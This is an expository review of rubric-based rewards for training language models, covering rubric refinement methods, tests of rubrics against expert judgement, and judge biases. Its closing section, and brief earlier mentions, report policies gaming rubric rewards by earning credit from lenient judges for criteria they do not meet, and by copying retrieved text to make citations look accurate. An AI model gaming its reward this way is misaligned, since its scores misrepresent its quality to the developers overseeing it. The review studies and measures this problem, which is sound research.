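Average quality before training is 0.5 in every case. Reversing the worst half makes almost no difference, because the trained policy seldom produces those responses. Reversing the best half removes most of the improvement, and weakening the penalty lowers quality further. The average reward is the same for all three, so a developer who watched only the reward would see it rise from 0.81 to 0.95 while quality fell from 0.63 to 0.55. Zhang and colleagues call this reward over-optimization. They also show that a reward that ranks only the top tenth correctly comes close to the ideal result after moderate training.

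The proof assumes that training reaches its optimum and that no two responses tie. Rubrics often produce ties, especially when nearly all responses meet their criteria (saturation), as with the two limewater answers. A prompt whose responses all tie gives GRPO no training signal. The theorem therefore describes a reward that misranks the best responses, whereas a saturated rubric gives them the same score. A developer can fix either problem by adding criteria that separate excellent responses from good ones.

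The starting model rarely writes excellent responses, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. A judge uses it to score a pool of candidate responses, and GPT-4.1 adds or revises criteria to capture how the two highest-scoring responses differ. The judge then rescores the pool and the cycle repeats. In one example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms received the same score. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion that the answer should say urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two met it.

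In the experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with rubrics refined in different ways. The weaker source of responses was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the stronger was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Win rates are how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% |
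| Refined with one weaker pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one stronger pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four stronger pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

Training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a win rate of 25.8% in the health domain. This was higher than with the unrefined rubric or the one refined using a weaker pair of answers, but lower than with the rubrics refined using stronger pairs. Strong answers were therefore more useful for refining rubrics than as examples to imitate. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

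GPT-4.1 writes the criteria, and neither human preferences nor any other test filters them before training. GPT-4.1 also decides the win rates, so those figures partly show that the refined rubrics express GPT-4.1's own preferences more fully. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup so that disagreement between the rubric writer and the final judge would not confound the comparison. HealthBench is a more independent check because it uses physicians' criteria, and the gain there was about five points.

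The measurements support the theory only in part. On pairs of strong responses, the initial rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors. Using four stronger pairs raised this to 49.2%. Using varied models lowered it to 47.9%, even though those rubrics trained the best policies. Accuracy on strong responses therefore can't be the only thing that determines how well a rubric trains a policy.

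### Adding criteria during training

A rubric that is complete before training can still miss faults that the policy develops later. OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, looks for new criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a control model writes the same number. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
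2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs, each with one response from either side. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights. Its instructions are to base every criterion on something in the responses and to look for signs that a response is gaming the rubric.
3. A language model merges criteria that overlap, leaving about eight.
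4. GPT-4.1 mini scores the policy's responses on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The next step starts again from the original rubric, so the added criteria always reflect recent responses. To motivate the method, the researchers bound the error in each update, assuming that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. The distance between the ideal update and the actual one is then at most *G* × *W*, where *W* is the total weight of the missing criteria and *G* measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion reduces *W*. But the argument assumes that every added criterion is part of true quality, and one that isn't would introduce a new error.

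They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting from human-written rubrics. The last column comes from models trained on expert science and mathematics questions, and the others from models trained on general requests.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Same, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
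| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| With criteria from pairs, original model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| With criteria from pairs, previous policy as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Comparing pairs of responses worked better than examining one at a time, and both beat fixed rubrics on every measure in the table. The largest gain, from 46.4% to 55.0% on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 points when corrected for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The fixed rubrics produced no improvement on the length-corrected measure.

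The researchers remove duplicate criteria but otherwise rely on o3-mini's opinion of whether an added criterion is good, without checking it against an outside standard. In one example, an expert's rubric for a question about making a chemical from glyoxal has 20 criteria, worth up to 51 points. With the original model as control, o3-mini added 13 more, worth 43, so almost half of the available points depended on criteria that nobody had tested. Some repeat the expert's requirements, such as starting from glyoxal and identifying the hazards of each step, so those requirements count twice. Another gives points for a concise answer, while others give points for details of purification and large-scale production. The benchmark results suggest that the added criteria help on average, but any single one may not.

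### DR Tulu: criteria from search results

The limits of the rubric writer's knowledge are a bigger problem when a question requires research. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. A rubric writer that relies on memory may not know about the evidence this model finds, so they also gave the rubric writer search results.

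Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each question from documents found by a web search, and these criteria stay in the rubric throughout training. During training, the policy researches the same question several times. GPT-4.1 reads all the answers, along with the material the policy found, and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, while negative criteria penalise undesirable patterns across the answers, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1 mini then scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and a version of GRPO updates the policy.

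To keep the rubric from growing without limit, the researchers delete any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. They rank the rest by standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary, and keep a fixed number of those that vary most.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names other warning signs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gives the temperature threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
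| Avoids aspirin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Says to seek urgent care | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule would delete the most important criterion, advising urgent care, because all four responses meet it. If the policy later stopped giving that advice, its reward would not fall until the rubric writer proposed the criterion again. DR Tulu reduces this risk by applying the rule only to criteria added during training. The rule also removes criteria that no response meets yet, even if they describe what the policy should learn next. A high standard deviation doesn't make a criterion important, since a trivial one such as "uses bullet points" could also reach 0.50.

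DR Tulu applies two standards to a new criterion. The criterion should draw on retrieved evidence, which helps the rubric writer get the facts right, and its scores should vary, which shows that it distinguishes between the current answers. Neither standard shows that meeting the criterion makes an answer better.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, a far more expensive system. To find out how much the evolving criteria contributed, Shao and colleagues also trained a version using only the initial search-based rubrics. Its average on three of the benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on rubrics, rather than from letting them evolve.

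Search also helped in a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, where the average score rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search results and to 55.6 with criteria written from memory. Nearly all of the gain was on one benchmark, which tests summaries of scientific literature, including their citation quality. The other three scores barely changed or fell.

The loop works without a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu was built from, replaced both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6. But changing criteria make the training reward harder to interpret, because the policy can earn the same reward for different things at different times. The runs with the highest training rewards did not always score highest on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues attribute this to differences between the judges and criteria used in training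 and those used in the benchmarks. A developer who trains this way needs a fixed test outside the loop to know whether the policy is improving.

### Putting new criteria to the test

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) check each criterion before adding it to the rubric. They are particularly concerned about criteria that sound sensible but don't help. In one example, a rubric for a question about Australia's capital has one criterion for the right answer and two for style. A response that correctly says "Canberra" but fails both style criteria scores 1/3, while a wrong answer that meets both scores 2/3.

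The most direct test would be to train one policy with the criterion and another without it, then compare their responses. That is far too expensive to do for every candidate, so Yang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a developer can skip the training. They assume that training makes the policy satisfy every criterion and otherwise changes it as little as possible. The trained policy then behaves like the starting model with every response that breaks a criterion removed, because any other reweighting of the remaining responses would move it further from its starting point. The average quality after training therefore equals the average quality of the starting model's responses that satisfy the rubric. Real training falls short of this ideal. The policy Mehta and colleagues trained on expert rubrics still missed more than a quarter of the criteria, and a policy may also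 learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criterion.

In practice, the method replaces these averages with two comparisons between artificial responses. In the removal test, a language model writes a response that meets the existing rubric and the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only the new criterion. Another language model compares the two versions. If it prefers the original, meeting the criterion seems to improve the response.

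This test alone can let in unnecessary criteria, because removing content often makes a response worse. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps." Editing a good answer to break this criterion removes all its reasoning and leaves only the final choice. The criterion passes because the edited answer is worse.

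In the addition test, a language model writes the best response it can that breaks the new criterion but satisfies the rest of the rubric, then edits the response to satisfy the new criterion too. For the prime-number question, the response might explain that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the criterion fails. A new criterion is added to the rubric only if the version that satisfies it wins both comparisons.

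The rubric starts empty and grows one criterion at a time. The method can split a broad criterion into narrower ones. It removes the broad one first, then tests each replacement separately to keep useless fragments of a useful criterion out of the rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested whether language models can identify the better of two rubrics more accurately by comparing responses written to fit them than by reading the rubrics alone. They had one model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models which version was better. Depending on the model and benchmark, accuracy was 15% to 72% when the models read only the rubrics and 65% to 91% when they compared responses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on HealthBench rose from 15% to 76%. The extra criterion may make a rubric look more thorough, and its harm may be visible only in a response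 that follows it.

Of the methods that find criteria without human labels, this one has the clearest rule for rejecting a criterion. The rule still relies on a language model's preference between two whole responses, the kind of holistic judgement that rubrics were meant to replace. This comparison is easier than usual because the two versions differ mainly in one respect. But editing a response to satisfy an additional criterion often makes it longer, and Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. A criterion that adds only length could therefore pass both tests.

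## Do rubric scores track quality? Tests against experts

The method in *Rubrics on Trial* assumes that a choice between two whole responses is more reliable than a rubric. Education researchers have long debated whether this is true. In 2026, several teams tested rubric scores against experts' choices, grades and writing.

### Choosing the better of two

In comparative judgement, a person looks at two pieces of work and says which is better, without giving either a mark. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who set out the theory in 1927, observed that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at putting a value on one. A teacher may be unsure whether an essay deserves 62 or 68, but sure that it is better than the next one in the pile.

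Researchers usually turn these choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece of work a strength *θ*:

P(A beats B) = *e*^*θ*(A) / (*e*^*θ*(A) + *e*^*θ*(B))

Only the difference between the strengths matters. People should choose A about 67% of the time if it is 0.7 stronger than B, and about 80% of the time if it is 1.4 stronger. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. Reward models trained on human preferences often use the same formula.

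Comparisons don't require criteria written in advance, so experts can take into account qualities they recognise but can't put into words, which Sadler argued preset lists miss. But a choice doesn't record the expert's reasons, and a strength score only shows how a piece of work compares with the others in the set.

### JudgmentBench

It is hard to test rubrics against comparisons fairly, because each method defines quality, and whichever one supplies the right answers automatically scores better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, avoided this by creating responses whose order of quality they had fixed beforehand. Their 30 tasks came from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and finding the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. Each task came with a rubric written by legal experts.

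Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. Each level's prompt set a higher or lower standard for the same six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought the differences between the answers were realistic for junior lawyers' work.

The researchers then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs. The lawyers switched methods with each new task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

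| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task to rank the three levels, then compared this ranking with the intended one. A perfect match scores 1, swapping two neighbouring levels scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. An average of 0.908 is about what you would get if neighbouring levels were swapped in five or six of 30 tasks and the rest were ranked perfectly. The win rate is calculated from each lawyer's judgements separately. It is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or scored it higher, with ties counting as half.

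The gap looks much larger in the correlation than in the win rate because pooling judgments magnifies a small advantage. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on a typical task. If they judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. A developer with 17 experts should therefore look at the correlation, while one with a single expert should look at the win rate, where comparisons led by 13 points.

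Scores varied widely, so uniformly high marks do not explain why the rubrics failed. Most of the variation had little to do with the intended levels. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. When the scores differed, the higher-level answer usually got more points.

Language models showed the same pattern. All eight that judged the answers both ways had a higher win rate with comparisons. GPT-5.4 also had a problem with criteria that subtract points. Its deductions cancelled out the extra points that better answers had earned. When the researchers removed those deductions, its rubric scores matched the intended order much better. Removing the lawyers' deductions made little difference.

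Comparisons took less than half the time of rubric scoring, but that saving depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, while ten make 45. At the median times, judging all 45 pairs would take about 86 minutes, and scoring ten answers with a rubric would take about 47. Researchers can save time by comparing only a sample of the pairs. The figures also don't include the time experts spent writing the rubrics.

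### How much of the advantage was length?

The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they were not simply choosing by length, but length may have influenced them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by bringing back 12 of the lawyers to judge revised versions of 300 of their earlier pairs. Each revised pair kept the excellent answer but replaced the other with a new one, written at the same lower level but longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers won 70.3% of the original pairs and 43.7% of the revised ones.

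To separate the two influences, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

70.3 = 50 + *Q* + *L*

43.7 = 50 + *Q* − *L*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *L* = 13.3, and adding them gives *Q* = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which the excellent answers originally beat chance, or about 66%. The 95% confidence interval for *Q* is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2.

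With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures come from different sets of answers, and nobody scored the new, longer answers with rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the methods would remain if all answers were equally long.

Some of the length effect may also reflect real differences in quality. A longer legal memo can cover more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they got longer. In the original data, a larger difference in length did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer answer. They chose the higher-level answer in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest length differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

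Creating quality levels by prompting has drawbacks too. The six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear, and choosing between two answers is harder when they are better in different ways. A further test with mixed qualities gave similar results with language models as judges, but no lawyers took part. The levels also probably overlapped, because when the researchers checked them with GPT-5.4, it preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

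The result also applies only to the rubrics that came with the tasks. Some had two or three criteria and others more than 20, and they were written without the three levels in mind. If a rubric mostly checks whether a memo mentions the right clauses, two memos that mention them will get similar scores even if one has the more careful analysis. Averaging scores from more lawyers would not help, because they would all be applying the same criteria. JudgmentBench is good evidence that an expert's rubric can miss differences that other experts notice, but it doesn't show whether a rubric written to capture those differences would have done as well as comparisons.

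### Law exams, where the two methods matched

Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, describes a study in which Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 students' answers from four final exams at US law schools. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it didn't. Comparing answers in pairs with the rubric did no better than grading them one at a time.

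Several differences from JudgmentBench could explain this. Students vary in which legal issues they notice, and rubrics are good for counting those issues. The comparisons also used a rubric, so the study tested whether comparing adds anything to a rubric, not whether it can replace one. Finally, the study judged results against the grades of the professor who supplied the rubric, which probably favours grades based on it.

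Nagl also argues that exams need rubrics even if comparisons rank answers better. A student who fails is entitled to reasons, and a rank doesn't explain the failure. It also depends on how well the other students do. Nagl, who discloses working on rubric judges, accepts that comparisons suit leaderboards, where only the order matters.

But a language-model judge can disagree with examiners even when it has their criteria. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, language models wrote three rulings for the exam that admits people to a public-procurement appeals board. A language-model judge with the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the rulings between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The judge may have missed the errors or given them too little weight.

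### Who wrote the rubric

JudgmentBench used rubrics written by experts, but most developers have a language model write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters, using 1,147 pairs of responses that people had already compared. The pairs were chosen because they could easily mislead a judge, for example because the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long.

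Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most final rubrics have four to six criteria. The annotators saw only the prompt, so they could not tailor the criteria to the response that people had preferred.

Judges then chose the better response without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. Reward models and ordinary judges without rubrics were right about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Methods where a model wrote its own rubric reached about 58%. Human rubrics added about 27 points. Since the judge and its instructions stayed the same, that difference comes from the rubrics. Giving the models more computing time did little to improve the rubrics they wrote.

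Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to requirements that a prompt implies but doesn't state. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly visitors implies rest breaks and routes without stairs. Models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria, but often failed to infer the unstated requirements.

The 27 points are probably more than a developer would see on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected hard ones. The models also had no reference answer, whereas the model in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, whose rubrics did about as well as physicians', had one.

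Shen and colleagues (2026), cited in *Rubricon*, found that carelessly generated rubrics can make a judge less accurate. Such rubrics leave out important qualities, combine several requirements in one criterion, or favour the worse response. A judge using one has to award points for the wrong things instead of using everything it notices.

Shen and colleagues also proposed a way to find criteria that favour worse responses, which *Rubricon* adopts. The method takes responses to the same prompt from a strong model and a weak one, and subtracts the share of weak responses that meet a criterion from the share of strong ones that do. If two of five strong responses and all three weak ones meet it, the difference is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. *Rubricon* removes any criterion with a difference below −0.1. The method assumes that the stronger model's responses are better, which is usually true. But it could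 remove a criterion that penalises a fault only strong models have, such as needless complexity.

Across five benchmarks, rubrics from the full *Rubricon* method agreed with human standards 9% more closely than those from the best rival method. On four of the benchmarks, the human standard was an expert's rubric. If experts' rubrics rank responses as poorly as they did in JudgmentBench, agreeing with them is only limited evidence that a rubric tracks quality.

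Experts' rubrics may have faults that a developer can find before using them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrowed a measure from educational testing called the content validity ratio. A panel of *N* experts votes on whether each criterion is essential. If *n* of them say yes, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

With five experts, a criterion with four votes has a ratio of (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6, and one with a single vote has a ratio of −0.6. The researchers then checked whether criteria with higher ratios also carried more points. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, they tended to carry fewer. A fever rubric would have this fault if it gave five points for listing other warning signs and two for sending the baby to hospital, and a response that never mentioned a hospital could still score well.

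However, GPT-5.5 played all five experts on the panel, including a paramedic and a cardiologist for a task about emergency heart care. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.5 often disagreed with the human experts about what matters most. Since models in RubricBench were poor at identifying unstated priorities, the human experts may have been right in some of the ten cases. A developer could use the measure to decide which rubrics a human expert should recheck.

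Aich and colleagues also deliberately damaged sound rubrics, for example by merging criteria or making them vague, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It answered correctly 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a developer who asks a model to check a sound rubric may be told it has faults. A statistical classifier that used measurements such as the content validity ratio identified 75.0% of the faults, but it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer checking a new rubric can't do.

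### How the judge applies it

Two judges can also score the same response differently with the same rubric. Wolfe lists several biases of language-model judges, including a preference for their own writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that models preferred their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. This matters when a developer uses one company's model to compare that company's products with a competitor's. Such a preference can affect scores much more on a criterion like "explains the risk clearly" than on one like "gives the temperature threshold for fever". JudgmentBench largely avoids the problem because the same model wrote all its answers.

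Changes in wording also affect the verdicts. One study that Nagl reviews found that judges agreed less with people after a language model had expanded human-written criteria. Judges also agreed less with people when they graded on a finer scale than yes or no. Even with the wording fixed, updating the judge changed its severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who tracks scores over several months should therefore keep the same judge, or rescore the old responses when the judge changes.

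*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether careful wording is enough to make criteria work. The researchers asked a model to write relevant criteria that would separate good responses from bad ones and lead different judges to the same verdict. On 750 pairs from RubricBench, judges using these criteria were right 48.4% of the time, compared with 48.1% using criteria written without those instructions. Choosing among revised criteria by how they performed on six sample responses raised accuracy to 49.0%, but nearly 18% of the chosen revisions no longer fitted the task. Removing irrelevant revisions first and then choosing by performance gave 49.9%. All four figures are about what guessing would give, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the gains.

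It also matters whether a judge considers the criteria together or separately. Gunjal and colleagues trained better policies with a single mark based on the whole rubric than with separate verdicts on each criterion. In the US law exams, scoring each part of the rubric separately did not improve on a single overall grade based on the rubric. But a single mark does not show which criteria a response failed, and developers often want a rubric for that information.

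Qian and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps the separate verdicts. They arranged expert-written criteria in trees, with broad qualities divided into narrower ones, and edited good responses to break particular criteria. A judge had to find all the broken criteria and no others. In one version, the judge received each criterion alone. In another, it also received the criterion's place in the tree, so "does not recommend aspirin" might appear under "safety" and "choice of medicine". In a third, it first identified the branches that might contain a problem and then checked only those.

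| Judge and number of broken criteria | Criterion alone | With its place in the tree | Branches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one | 26.8% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, several in different branches | 23.9% | 28.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one | 33.9% | 37.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, several in different branches | 40.6% | 41.9% | 38.5% |

Showing the judge where a criterion sits in the rubric helped in every case, by about one to four points. Checking branches first made results worse, because a judge that wrongly dismisses a branch misses any faults inside it. *Rubricon*, by contrast, shows its judge only one criterion and the response, without the user's prompt, which can work only if every criterion is fully self-contained.

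The percentages in the table are low partly because the test is strict. If a rubric has 11 criteria and the judge is right about each one 90% of the time, it will get all 11 right only 31% of the time. A few wrong verdicts may cancel out in a total score, but a single one can reverse the result under a rule that fails a response for breaking any criterion.

The formula for combining verdicts mattered less. Qian and colleagues compared four ways of weighting and adding the same verdicts on the same criteria, and each judge's accuracy varied by no more than two points. A developer with limited time should probably work on the criteria and the judge before adjusting the weights, except where a single failure would be dangerous.

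### When rubrics prefer AI writing to experts' writing

Meta's researchers found a case in which rubrics made judges' preferences more extreme. They first described it in a blog post in September 2026, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

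When a judge simply chose the better of the two sections, it preferred the AI's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. GPT-5.6 then wrote a rubric for each section from the rest of the paper. With these rubrics, the AI's version got the higher score every time.

The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section might mention. A model could meet most of the criteria by packing a summary of the whole paper into its introduction, while the original author lost points for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere. Matching the length did not fix this, because the model could still mention more things in the same space. Training a model on these scores would teach it to write more of these summaries.

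To repair the rubrics, Li and colleagues used the experts' writing as a guide. They did not edit each rubric by hand, but improved the instructions from which a model writes all of them:

1. A model writes rubrics by following the current instructions, and a judge scores the original and AI-written sections.
2. A second model sees the average difference between the scores and the cases in which the AI's version won.
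3. It revises the instructions to widen the difference in favour of the originals. It must do so for reasons of quality, not because of superficial signs that a machine wrote the text.
4. The cycle repeats, and the researchers keep the best instructions.

The study used 52 sections from 13 papers and held back five of the papers for checking. On those five, the original sections at first scored 4.2 points below the AI's versions. They scored up to 2.76 points above them under the new rubrics, which gave credit for choosing what to include, being economical, and keeping to the section's purpose.

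The method rewards any criterion that separates human writing from AI writing, so its rubrics could detect human authorship instead of quality. Li and colleagues checked this with human papers of different quality. The best-written papers scored an average of 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions, the middle group 0.95 higher and the worst 0.37 higher. The rubrics therefore respond to differences in quality among human papers. But even the worst group scored higher than GPT-5.6, which could mean that GPT-5.6 writes worse than a poor academic writer or that the rubrics still favour human authorship.

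A model's preference for its own writing seems to have only a small effect on its scores. When Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the AI versions for the held-back papers, it scored the human versions 1.35 points above its own, while GPT-5.6 scored them 1.79 points above. When the rubric writer had also seen the original section, both judges put the human versions about 2.5 points ahead. The judge's ability mattered more. Even with the improved rubrics, the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones.

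The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics as rewards. For paper sections, they repeated the cycle, producing three sets of rubrics and training on two of them. GPT-5.6 gave the scores in the table, on a scale where the human text gets 10. For paper sections, the table shows each model's lowest score across the three sets.

| Writing task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
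|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The trained model had an advantage over the other models because it had learned from rubrics of the same kind. It tied with Claude Opus 5.5 on the one set for paper sections that it had not trained on, but it remained far behind on Wikipedia sections. Li and colleagues attribute that gap partly to a weak judge during training.

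Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) notes that only 38 human judgements supported a claim by one of the researchers, Jason Weston, to have "solved the AI slop problem". The researchers made these judgements themselves, without knowing which model had written each text. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and in 19 of 20 stories. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the training probably improved the model's writing, at least by the researchers' standards.

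But no one in these tests compared the AI's writing with the experts' originals, so the human judgements do not test the method's assumption that the originals are better. The blog post *on slop 1* offers a little support for that assumption. Its author ranked human text against a model's rewritten versions without knowing which was which and preferred the human text 90% of the time, while a language-model judge preferred it 5% of the time. This is one person's taste, but it suggests that readers and language-model judges do disagree. A stronger test would have experts from outside Meta choose blind between original and AI-written sections, and would then check whether the repaired rubrics predict their choices.

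## How models exploit rubric rewards, and what reduces it

Reward hacking can have two causes when the reward comes from a rubric. Sometimes the judge gives credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet. Other times the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

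### Measuring false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger, open model. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored responses with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

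On the untrained model's responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts. GPT-4o mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and in most of its errors it marked a criterion as met when the majority did not. In science, it made this error in 19.8% of verdicts and the opposite error in 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

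exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the policy's answer about the feverish baby at first only avoids aspirin. At the next check, the judge also credits it with the hospital advice (5 points) and the temperature threshold (3 points). If all three panel models find no threshold in the answer, the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate covers only new credit, so it excludes what the model could already do before training. The estimate is also cautious, because credit that even one panel model accepts doesn't count as exploitation.

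| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The policy trained with GPT-4o mini improved at first. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6% on HealthBench. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

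The panel is also made up of models, so its verdicts can be wrong. On responses that medical and science experts had graded, the panel models had macro-F1 scores between 79 and 81, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o mini between 74 and 76. These figures suggest that the panel is a better guide than GPT-4o mini, but not that it is better than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel may have wrongly rejected some of the credit counted in the 15–21%. Each setting also had only one training run.

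### Three mistakes that judges repeat

Across the four runs, the training judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected in 53,447 cases. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the explanations into three kinds of mistake. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
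| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Says to go to hospital and explains why | Says to go to hospital but gives no reason |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that fever at this age can be a sign of serious infection | Says to go to hospital at once |
| Accepting something related | 29.4% | States that 38 °C or above counts as a fever | Explains how to use a thermometer |

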